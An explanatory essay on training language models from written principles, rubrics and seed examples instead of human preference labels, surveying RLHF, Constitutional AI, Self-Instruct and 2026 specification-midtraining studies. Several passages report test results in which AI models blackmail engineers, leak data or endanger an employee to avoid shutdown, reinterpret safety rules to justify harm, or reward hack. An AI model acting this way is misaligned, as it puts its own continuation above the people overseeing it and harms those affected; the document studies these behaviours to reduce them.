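# Writing principles, rubrics and seed examples instead of labelling: what it costs and how errors spread

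## What people write, and what the model does with it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. At that point it is fluent but not much use as an assistant, because it may well continue a question with whatever tends to follow such a question on a web page. Developers therefore train it further to answer the way they want. Since the first chat assistants, a central way to guide this training has been the label, a human judgment of the model's output. Most often, a person picks the better of two answers.

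People can write a general rule, a marking scheme or a few example tasks instead of labelling data, and a model then uses that text many thousands of times. Any text written once for this purpose is called a written input. Expansion is the step in which a model turns a written input into training examples, documents or scores.

### How labels train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method it is named after into three steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied all three to the model GPT-3.

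They began with fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on chosen examples. The examples here were good answers that people had written to some 13,000 prompts. After that, a team of 40 contractors turned from writing to judging and ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual form, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two such numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

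P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this, and nobody labelled any of the answers. A contractor's label on one pair of answers therefore also affects how the assistant is trained on answers the contractor never read. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that the reward in this method comes from a model and not directly from a person. Both approaches use a model between the person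 and the training, and the dispute is over what the person should give that model.

A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One answer warns her that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and refers her to a pharmacist. Another tells her that both are common medicines and that she should take them with food. A nurse compares the two answers and picks the warning, and this choice is the label. The nurse may also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to better or worse before training on it.

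The nurse picks an answer without giving a reason. From thousands of such pairs, the reward model has to infer whether people preferred the warning, the referral to a pharmacist, or merely the longer answer. A preference for longer answers is a known bias in this kind of data. The pick is also relative, so an answer can be chosen even when both are wrong. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the task as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy choices that may differ from person to person.

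### When an answer takes hours to judge

Labelling rests on the intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This holds for the ibuprofen question, where a pharmacist needs perhaps a minute to judge the answers. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs from about $1 to more than $10.

Judging a model's output costs more when the output is a contract, a financial model or a full review of a patient's medication. The best figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The 220 published tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average. An expert grading a model's attempt for the first time needed 109 minutes, at a cost of about $86. The true cost is probably higher, because this figure uses median wages and the experts who set the tasks averaged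 14 years of experience. The grades were used to rank models, not to train them, but labelling the same work for training would require the same reading. One such review for each of the 33,000 prompts in OpenAI's 2022 comparison data would cost roughly $2.8 million.

Paying experts does not guarantee that they will agree. Experts in GDPval agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. Lawyers' time costs even more. *JudgmentBench* (2026), for which 51 lawyers assessed model outputs on 30 tasks, values their time at $125 to $1,000 an hour.

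Preference labels also go out of date. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the current family of models, because each family has its own habits. A team that trains a new model will therefore often want new comparisons. He says a smaller contract with a data company might last six weeks and cost around $500,000. A rule about dangerous drug combinations isn't tied in this way to the model that was in training when someone wrote it.

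### Three texts for the same question

The warfarin question can stand for all three kinds of written input. The texts below are illustrations.

A principle is one general rule or value, such as "Prefer the answer that puts a serious risk to the reader's health before everything else", which doesn't mention warfarin or even medicine. Developers usually gather principles into a specification, a document on how a model should behave, which some call a constitution or a model spec. Developers can use a principle in two ways. They can have the model draft an answer, criticise the draft against the principle and rewrite it, and then fine-tune on the rewritten version. They can also give the nurse's job to a judge model, a language model that applies principles or a rubric to an output and returns a verdict or a score. Here the judge model reads the principle and both answers and picks one, and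 its picks train a reward model just as the nurse's would.

A written principle can be reused many times because it applies to every prompt. Bai and colleagues, whose Constitutional AI is the best-known version of the method, wrote 16 principles on harmful answers and drew one at random for each rewrite. They made four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, so they used each principle for about 46,000 rewrites on average. Principles this broad supply only the standard for an answer. The relevant facts, such as the danger of combining warfarin and ibuprofen, have to come from the model's earlier training.

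A rubric puts the knowledge on the page. It is a weighted list of criteria for grading answers, usually to one particular prompt, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask of it that the criteria be explicit, organised, separable and open to independent checking. In the finest-grained kind, each criterion is a yes-or-no matter. A pharmacist might write three for the warfarin question:

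- The answer states that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone who takes warfarin (weight 5).
- The answer does not tell the patient that the combination is safe (weight 3).
- The answer names signs of bleeding that call for urgent care (weight 2).

A judge model marks each line of the list as met or not met. The score is often calculated by adding up the weights of the lines the answer meets and dividing by the total weight of all the lines. The answer that warned the patient and sent her to a pharmacist, but left out the signs of bleeding, earns 8 out of 10, or 0.8. "Take them with food" earns 0 if the judge correctly reads it as a claim that the combination is safe. These scores can then replace a reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, a method called rubric rewards.

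*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for medical assistants, requires its criteria to be worded exactly. A criterion must give the actual value from the patient's record, such as "creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL", because a response with the wrong number could still meet "mentions the creatinine value". For decisions that affect safety, one criterion must check that the response makes no dangerous recommendation, as the pharmacist's second criterion does.

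The pharmacist's list works for any number of the model's answers to this question. But the next patient takes lithium, so that prompt needs a new list. Writing one for each prompt takes time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each rubric that the project accepted.

There are two ways round this, and both make rubrics harder to distinguish from principles. One is to write a rubric broad enough for everything. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) grades whole conversations between patients and health assistants with a single safety rubric, which includes a warning to the judge that even a request for a repeat prescription may involve a hidden interaction between medicines. The other is to let a model write the rubrics. The design rules about creatinine are instructions to a model, and Lambert reprints a similar prompt that asks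 for 7 to 20 weighted items per science question. People then write only one page of advice on how to write criteria.

A seed example is a task or case that a person writes so that a model can generate more like it. In the running case, it could be the patient's question, "I take warfarin and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?", and a good answer that gives the warning, the reason for it and the advice to see a pharmacist. The model gets a few such examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot prompting, and might then write a question about lithium and ibuprofen, or one about St John's wort and the contraceptive pill. Developers either have a model write the answers too and fine-tune on the pairs, or keep only the new questions and use them as prompts for reinforcement learning.

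A model can generate any number of tasks from one seed this way. Self-Instruct popularized the idea, but other methods use it too. Bai and colleagues started with 42,496 prompts written by people and had a model generate another 140,335 by few-shot prompting, for a total of 182,831. But a seed doesn't show which of its features matter. If it asks about two medicines that are dangerous together, the model could follow the pattern "questions about dangerous combinations" or "questions about two medicines". If it follows the first, the training data will include no cases where a patient can safely take both medicines.

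### The claim in dispute

Bai and colleagues express the hope behind principles, rubrics and seed examples when they say people should provide "a small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight". They add that tens of thousands of labels are not legible, because nobody can read them all and summarise what a model would learn from them together. The strong version of the claim is that a modest amount of careful writing, once a model has expanded it, can replace those labels at lower cost and with no loss of quality. People who believe this and people who don't disagree on four questions.

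One question is whether people can write down what they want. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning from human feedback developed because they often cannot, as a way to train for goals that are hard to specify. A pharmacist can list dangerous drug combinations, but she may not be able to describe the tone that stops a worried patient from taking ibuprofen without also scaring the patient off warfarin. She would still recognise that tone at once if she compared an answer that had it with one that didn't.

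Whether writing costs less than labelling depends on the kind of text. A principle is short and applies to every prompt, while a rubric takes an expert 15 minutes or more to write and covers only one. Either may need several rounds of revision before a model applies it as intended, and the cost should include that time.

If one nurse in twenty picks the wrong answer by accident, the mistakes go in different directions and a large data set mostly averages them out. But if the pharmacist's rubric names the wrong medicine, every answer to that question gets the wrong score, and a flawed principle causes errors across all prompts. More data does not fix these systematic errors, which repeat in the same direction across many items. Lambert's similar rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic preference data is the reverse. A flawed score also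 encourages reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. Labels can have both problems too, as the preference for long answers shows, so the disagreement is about how much worse a short text makes them.

The remaining question is how much people still need to check. Someone must check whether the judge model applies the criteria as the pharmacist intended and whether the generated questions resemble those of real patients. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with their experts on 66% of comparisons, only five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another, but they do not consider it a full substitute for the experts. If experts have to reread most of what the model produces, they are effectively labelling again. Writing is therefore worthwhile only if experts can check a sample that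 is small enough to be inexpensive and large enough to catch the errors that matter.

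## The case for a short set of principles

Every assistant follows some set of principles, even if nobody has written them down. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic make this point in their case for Constitutional AI. If contractors keep picking answers that refuse to discuss a difficult subject, the developer has in effect adopted a rule in favour of refusing, and may not notice until training is over. People can read a written rule and argue about it before training begins, and changing it means editing a sentence instead of paying for a new round of labels. More recent supporters add that a written rule can include its reasons, which a choice between two answers can't. A model that has learned why a rule exists might apply it sensibly in situations the training data doesn't cover.

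### From sixteen principles to a trained assistant

Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only on human labels for helpfulness. It did what users asked, even when the request was harmful. The researchers gave it prompts that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had written to provoke bad answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.

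The researchers then use a standard instruction to have the model identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its own answer. The model writes that hacking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite its answer, it advises the user against the idea. The model can repeat this cycle with other principles. The researchers then drop the critiques and the bad answers, and fine-tune a fresh model on the original requests paired with the good replies. They mix in ordinary helpful answers so that the new model stays useful.

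The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and in the larger models, rewriting without a critique worked almost as well. The number of principles did not significantly affect harmlessness scores, which favours a short set. Bai and colleagues still saw a use for a longer list because they expected it to produce more varied behaviour.

In the next stage, a judge model applies principles in place of a human labeller. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge compares them using one of 16 further principles. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one closer to what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers record the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, so a 60% preference counts for less than a 95% one. This worked much better than recording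 only a win or loss. They combine the judge's 182,831 verdicts on harm with human verdicts on helpfulness and train the reward model, which they call a preference model, on the mixture. From there the method is the same as with human labels. A model also wrote most of the prompts for this stage, adding 965,442 to those from the earlier stages.

Crowdworkers tested the models by chatting with them and choosing between two models' answers at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into scores under Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess. The constitutional models were significantly more harmless than the models trained on human harm labels, and not much less helpful. They also almost never dodged a question. When they objected to a request, they explained why, whereas the label-trained assistant often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that".

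Part of this lead probably comes from a change in the instructions. When Anthropic collected its harm labels, it asked workers only about harm, and evasive answers often won. For the new test, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The label-trained model was therefore tested against a standard it hadn't been trained on, which Bai and colleagues say probably lowered its score. So the experiment doesn't show that 16 principles beat labels gathered under equally good instructions, but it does illustrate why developers like principles. Anthropic could adapt the constitutional model's training to the new standard by writing a few sentences, while the old labels still reflected the old standard.

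### The people who stayed in the process

Constitutional AI removed human labels on harm and kept people nearly everywhere else.

| What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for rewriting answers, 16 for comparing them |
| Comparisons of which answer was more helpful | 135,296 |
| Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 |
| Worked examples of critiques, rewrites and comparisons | a small number |
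| Comparisons of the finished models | 10,274 on helpfulness, 8,135 on harmlessness |

Helpfulness labels made up 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They also mattered at the start, because the model that wrote the critiques and rewrites had learned to follow instructions from human feedback. Without the worked examples, that model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a rewrite. To find out whether the method worked, the researchers went back to crowdworkers for more than 18,000 judgments.

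Bai and colleagues say they reduced human input on one question to an extreme to see whether that was viable. Their longer-term aim is to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible" rather than remove it. They thought a model could probably learn to be helpful without human feedback too, but left that for later work. They also warn that developers who need less human feedback may release models that few people have observed closely, with faults that nobody foresaw.

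Judged by that aim, the experiment did well on harm, where 32 principles and some worked examples replaced a labelling campaign. It provides much less evidence about helpfulness, which still relied on labels.

### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

Constitutional AI uses principles to correct and compare answers. In 2026 several groups also used them to teach the model what the principles say before it sees any examples of good behaviour.

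A set of good examples usually fits more than one rule. If a model learns from conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, it could learn that cheap and widely available things are better, that American things are better, or only a preference among cheeses. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this case in *Model Spec Midtraining* to test whether a written text can determine which lesson the model learns.

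Researchers wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons, one citing affordability and the other American culture. A model generated a large, varied collection of documents discussing each specification, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on each collection. This step is called midtraining because it comes after the first training on general text and before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

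A harder test put models in charge of a company's email. The messages showed that the company might replace the model, which could prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a specification for this test. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a good end doesn't justify such means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with one question and one answer, whereas the test involved an inbox full of messages and a set of tools. The table gives the share of tests in which two open models from Alibaba took a harmful action, which researchers call misalignment.

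| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers with the reasoning written out | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed to reach a comparable result, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the factor was about 60 with plain answers and about 10 when the examples included reasoning. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and with enough reasoning examples Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment without any documents. A model wrote the fine-tuning examples, so these figures measure how much generated data the documents replace and don't directly show how many human labels they could replace.

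Li and colleagues then asked what a specification should contain. They wrote three versions of the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules. Reasons were particularly effective at preventing a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%. The result supports including explanations, though it counts somewhat against keeping the text as short as possible.

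### A second draft with the text in hand

Anthropic had the same problem with its Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chat, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this training hadn't prepared them to act on their own with tools.

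Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations like those in the tests reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, used a judge model to discard every transcript in which the assistant did something wrong, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rest. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback worked even less well. The team suspects that this preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such a setting. This is some evidence in favour of principles, since preferences learned from one kind of task did not carry over to another.

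The results improved once the examples contained good reasoning as well as good conduct. The team generated the transcripts with added instructions to be open, admit uncertainty and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced misalignment to about 3%.

An even more efficient data set came from a different kind of situation. In the "difficult advice" data it is the user who faces a dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. One example, chosen at random, has a security specialist for a power grid asking how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead, and says that the decision belongs with the people who run the grid. The pipeline that produces these conversations has six steps:

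1. Divide the constitution into sections small enough to address one at a time.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem and a fair amount is at stake.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

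Training on about three million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) brought the misalignment rate down to about 1%, matching what the team had achieved with 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps. Without step 4 the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6 it was 19%, not far below the untreated model's 22%. The model that wrote the answers in step 5 had already been told to follow the constitution, but that instruction was not enough. Almost all of the benefit came from revising finished answers against the constitution. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding four years earlier that rewrites improved the answers even though the critiques were often poor.

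Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, as Li and colleagues had done with their specifications. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and subtypes of each. It then wrote the documents, and a fresh copy of Claude revised them. The team added stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large, well-made collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them were written for the blackmail test. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

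People still did a good deal of work. The prompt for the documents lists common surnames that Claude must avoid, and the guidance for step 4 notes that invented users greet the assistant politely and explain themselves at too much length. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of the data was one of the most important parts of the work. None of this is labelling, but someone had to read enough of the output to notice that the same surnames kept appearing.

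The content of the training text seems to matter, not just the extra training on careful, model-written documents. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested this with models of up to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They generated one set of conversations and stories from Claude's constitution and another, by nearly the same process, from a handbook on careful work that contained no values. Training on the handbook material made the models easier to trick into harmful answers. The constitution material made them harder to trick, by about 15 percentage points when the attack was spread over several turns, although it included no harmful requests. Subtracting the effect of the handbook from that of the constitution doubled the gain, but the models then also refused more harmless requests, by 10 to 18 percentage points.

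*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines these techniques to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Claude writes documents about the constitution and also writes questions to which its rules apply. gpt-oss-20b answers the questions with the constitution in its context, and a filter keeps the answers and reasoning that are consistent with the rules. In reinforcement learning, another Claude model checks each answer against the constitution and sets the reward. Human judgment enters this part of the training mainly through the constitution and the pipeline's instructions.

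### Where the effects fade

The studies by Li and by Kutasov both come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so replication by outsiders is especially important. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated both of Li's experiments and reproduced the email result. In the team's tests, the published models based on Qwen2.5 took a harmful action 3% of the time with the documents and 48% without them. When the team ran the fine-tuning itself, the rates were 6% and 44%.

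The cheese result looked weaker. Documents in praise of American culture may make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever happens in fine-tuning. The interesting claim is that the documents change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. To isolate this, Baines and colleagues measured a trait T, such as the rate of pro-American answers, under four kinds of training and calculated:

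T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

The result is above zero if the documents and the conversations reinforce each other. Across six models and two specifications, it was clearly above zero in six of twelve cases, marginally above zero in one, and no different from zero in five. Llama showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. The original data and scoring code were only partly available, so this was not an exact replication. Still, a developer cannot rely on an effect that appears in about half of the cases.

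Baines and colleagues also tested fine-tuning data that includes examples contradicting the text. They invented a port where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. On new cases where the approaches differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

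The documents' protection was less fragile in the email test, though still far from complete. When 2% of the examples contradicted the specification, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, but reached 65% without them. It also matters that these contrary examples all pointed in the same direction, as they would with a systematic error. Yet the motives the documents had taught still weakened when the researchers tried a mixture for the port in which a tenth of the examples favoured each side.

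The most awkward finding for supporters of principles is that models often failed to follow rules that appeared only in the text. Seven clauses of the charter could decide which crew got the work. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them, and models learned those five perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked cases. This weakens one attraction of a short text, that it should cover cases nobody has demonstrated. The port is a simple, made-up setting, and most results come from a single training run. The researchers also expect the leading AI companies to have better methods than the published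 ones.

Evidence on whether the effects last through later training is mixed. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in fictional dilemmas, another on as many about AI systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason by working on mathematics and coding problems. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst. On most of the more realistic chat tests, those two copies behaved much alike, and on tasks that required the model to act, the three did not differ significantly on average. In a few tests, the copy with bad examples behaved best.

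This is weaker evidence against principles than it seems, because the documents told stories about AI behaviour rather than explaining a specification. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The experiments may therefore be consistent, if the effect of documents lasts when later training supports it and fades when later training rewards something else. A result from Baines and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In one model, the charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases when the model answered without reasoning first.

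An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried the approach on a far more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team used a list of desirable traits to generate documents about Gemini and example conversations. It then tested the models in settings unlike the training data, such as playing a therapist whose client presses for confirmation of a delusion. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, and often added to the gains from the conversations. But the team first spent many weeks on failed attempts, in which the documents frequently damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could also list the traits without showing them in conversation.

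The team's most instructive failure came from training the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The researchers responded with a check in which a model reads batches of the data, lists recurring patterns and counts how often each occurs. They also advise teams with a limited budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting the answers, which fits the importance of the final rewrite in the work of Kutasov and colleagues. Because the conversations came from the same written traits as the documents, the Gemini results are good evidence for principles in general but weaker evidence for midtraining in particular.

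A specification may not make up for a badly designed reward. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it. According to the subtitle of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on generated documents also does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow once it has learned to reward hack.

### How the texts have grown

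The principles in use today are no longer very short. The principle for comparing answers that Bai and colleagues quote in 2022 is two sentences long. The new constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published on January 22, 2026, has separate sections, and Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude extract principles from individual ones. The constitution is still legible in the sense Bai and colleagues had in mind, since a person can read it from beginning to end. Lowet and Kurzeja also generated about 45 million tokens of training text from it.

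Two of the 2026 findings help explain why longer texts appeal to developers. Li and colleagues got better results from rules with reasons than from bare rules. The Gemini team suspects that its early failures came partly from using a short list of traits, because a trait was forced into every generated scenario whether or not it belonged there. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them.

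Developers disagree about what the extra length should contain. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Li and colleagues place it closer to a clear set of rules, and Claude's constitution closer to values and judgment that a model applies in context. Clauses have the advantage that a developer can test them separately. OpenAI does this by using prompts that target particular clauses of the Model Spec and checking whether the model's responses comply.

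Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, revised them as they went along, and thought a wider group of people should redo the work later. After too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became harsh with users who made harmful requests, or ended its answers by assuring them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Making the same correction with labels would have required new instructions for the crowdworkers and new comparisons.

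The same people often write a specification and study its effects. Amanda Askell, whom Li and colleagues cite as the first author of Claude's constitution, is also an author of Constitutional AI and of *Teaching Claude Why*. This overlap makes revision quick, because an author can see how a sentence affected the model and then reword it. It also means much of the best evidence for the method comes from people who have put years of work into it. A longer text leaves more room for contradictory clauses, and the hours spent drafting it are part of the work the method requires.

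## The case for a handful of seed examples

A developer with good principles still needs questions to train the model on. For Constitutional AI, crowdworkers wrote tens of thousands of them. The case for using a handful of seed examples instead rests largely on how well *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) worked. It started from 175 tasks written by the researchers and their labmates. GPT-3 expanded these into a training set, without human labels or answers from a stronger model, and the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on it.

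### How Self-Instruct works

Each seed has an instruction, an answer and sometimes an input, such as a paragraph in which the model should find all the country names. In 25 of the 175 tasks the answer comes from a short fixed list, as when the model has to decide whether a post contains hate speech. These are classification tasks. The other 150 are open. New tasks come from a loop of four steps:

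1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model. List them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and let GPT-3 continue from number nine.
2. Show GPT-3 31 seed instructions, each marked as classification or not, and have it sort the new instruction the same way.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and then the answer. For classification tasks, have it write the possible answers first and then an input to fit each one.
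4. Discard faulty or repetitive results and add the remaining instructions to the pool.

Step 3 reverses the order because GPT-3 otherwise tended to write examples that mostly had the same answer. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote a sentence without any.

The check for repetition in step 4 uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. If two instructions have m and n words, and the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order has L words, then:

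ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. This filter prevents repeated wording, which is only loosely related to repeated content. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with lithium?" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the filter would discard one, although a pharmacist would want both. "Is it safe to add ibuprofen to warfarin?" asks the same thing as the warfarin question but scores only 0.29 against it, so the filter would keep both.

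The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, or about 300 instructions for each seed. Generating them cost around $600 at OpenAI's prices in December 2022, and fine-tuning cost another $338. Neither figure includes the time people spent on the seeds.

Wang and colleagues tested the seed-trained model on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark that scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer from 0 to 100. The training raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written answers, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 tasks closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails, and two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. If answers with small flaws count as valid, the seed-trained model was 5% behind the same version of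 InstructGPT.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the benchmark's own human-built training tasks still worked much better than using the generated data alone, with a score of 49.5. The team thinks this is partly because the training and test tasks share a style. Combining the two sets of data raised the score to 51.6.

### Why the wrong answers did so little harm

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one example for each, and found that only 54% were valid in every respect. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) later reused the same 175 seeds in *REFINE-AF* with three much smaller open models, and checked 100 instructions from each. These models had some extra training before they wrote the answers, but the pattern was much the same.

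| Share of the sample | GPT-3 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% | 81% | 83% | 76% |
| The answer is correct and acceptable | 58% | 58% | 65% | 64% |

Supporters say a training set with 42% wrong answers can still be useful, though it would be close to useless for teaching facts, because the model already has the knowledge from its first training on ordinary text and the seeds supply the format and a range of tasks. Untuned GPT-3 scored badly mainly because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. An example that gets a date wrong still helps teach the model to answer the question and then stop. Wrong answers of this kind also tend to be scattered rather than systematic.

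The effect of more data fits this explanation. Improvement on the benchmark levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions. On the everyday tasks, it continued up to about 16,000 instructions and then nearly stopped, with more than two thirds of the data still unused. A model that was learning new facts would probably have kept improving for longer.

The errors did harm the model. When a later and stronger version of InstructGPT rewrote all the answers, the model trained on them did 10% better. That is an upper estimate of the harm, because the new answers may also have been clearer and better written, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some errors were also a consistent bias rather than scattered mistakes. One was the missing grammatical mistakes, which the team happened to notice and could correct. The team also worried that repeated rounds of generation could amplify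 social stereotypes in GPT-3, and it had no comparable fix for those.

REFINE-AF gives a reason to be cautious about the part of the argument that relies on the model's existing knowledge. Roy and colleagues compared plain Self-Instruct with a version that trained the generating model by reinforcement learning, using an automatic score for qualities such as naturalness and coherence. They report that with 15,000 instructions, their version did better on 64% to 66% of the benchmark tasks. Average scores rose only slightly, from 6.04 to 6.16 for Llama 2 7B, from 6.44 to 6.61 for Llama 2 13B, and from 6.00 to 6.13 for Mistral.

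All of these scores are below the 6.8 that untuned GPT-3 scored on the same benchmark, and far below 39.9. The two teams may have run the test differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models trained on the small models' data scored very poorly, even though people who checked that data found it as good as GPT-3's. Wang and colleagues had suspected that their method would work best with large models. A developer who only reads a sample of the generated tasks could miss that models trained on them perform poorly.

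### How far the new tasks get from the seeds

The seeds influence which tasks GPT-3 generates. If the prompt includes a coding task, GPT-3 is more likely to write another one, so Wang and colleagues recommend seeds that are as varied as possible. By their measures, the generated tasks were varied. Many instructions shared few words with any seed, and the 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the generated set.

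Different models may still produce similar tasks. When Roy and colleagues matched each instruction from their small models with the closest one in GPT-3's set, the average overlap was about 0.62, not far below the level at which Self-Instruct discards an instruction as a duplicate. They take this as a sign that small models can write good instructions. It could also mean that the same 175 seeds lead any model to write similar instructions, or that a short sentence will usually resemble at least one of 52,000 others.

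The method is weak on rare tasks. Wang and colleagues expected it to help most with tasks that are common in the model's original training text, and thought it might be brittle with unusual requests. In the running example, a model prompted for more questions about drug combinations would presumably write many about aspirin before it produced one about a drug for a rare disease. A pharmacist can add a seed for that drug only if she notices that it is missing.

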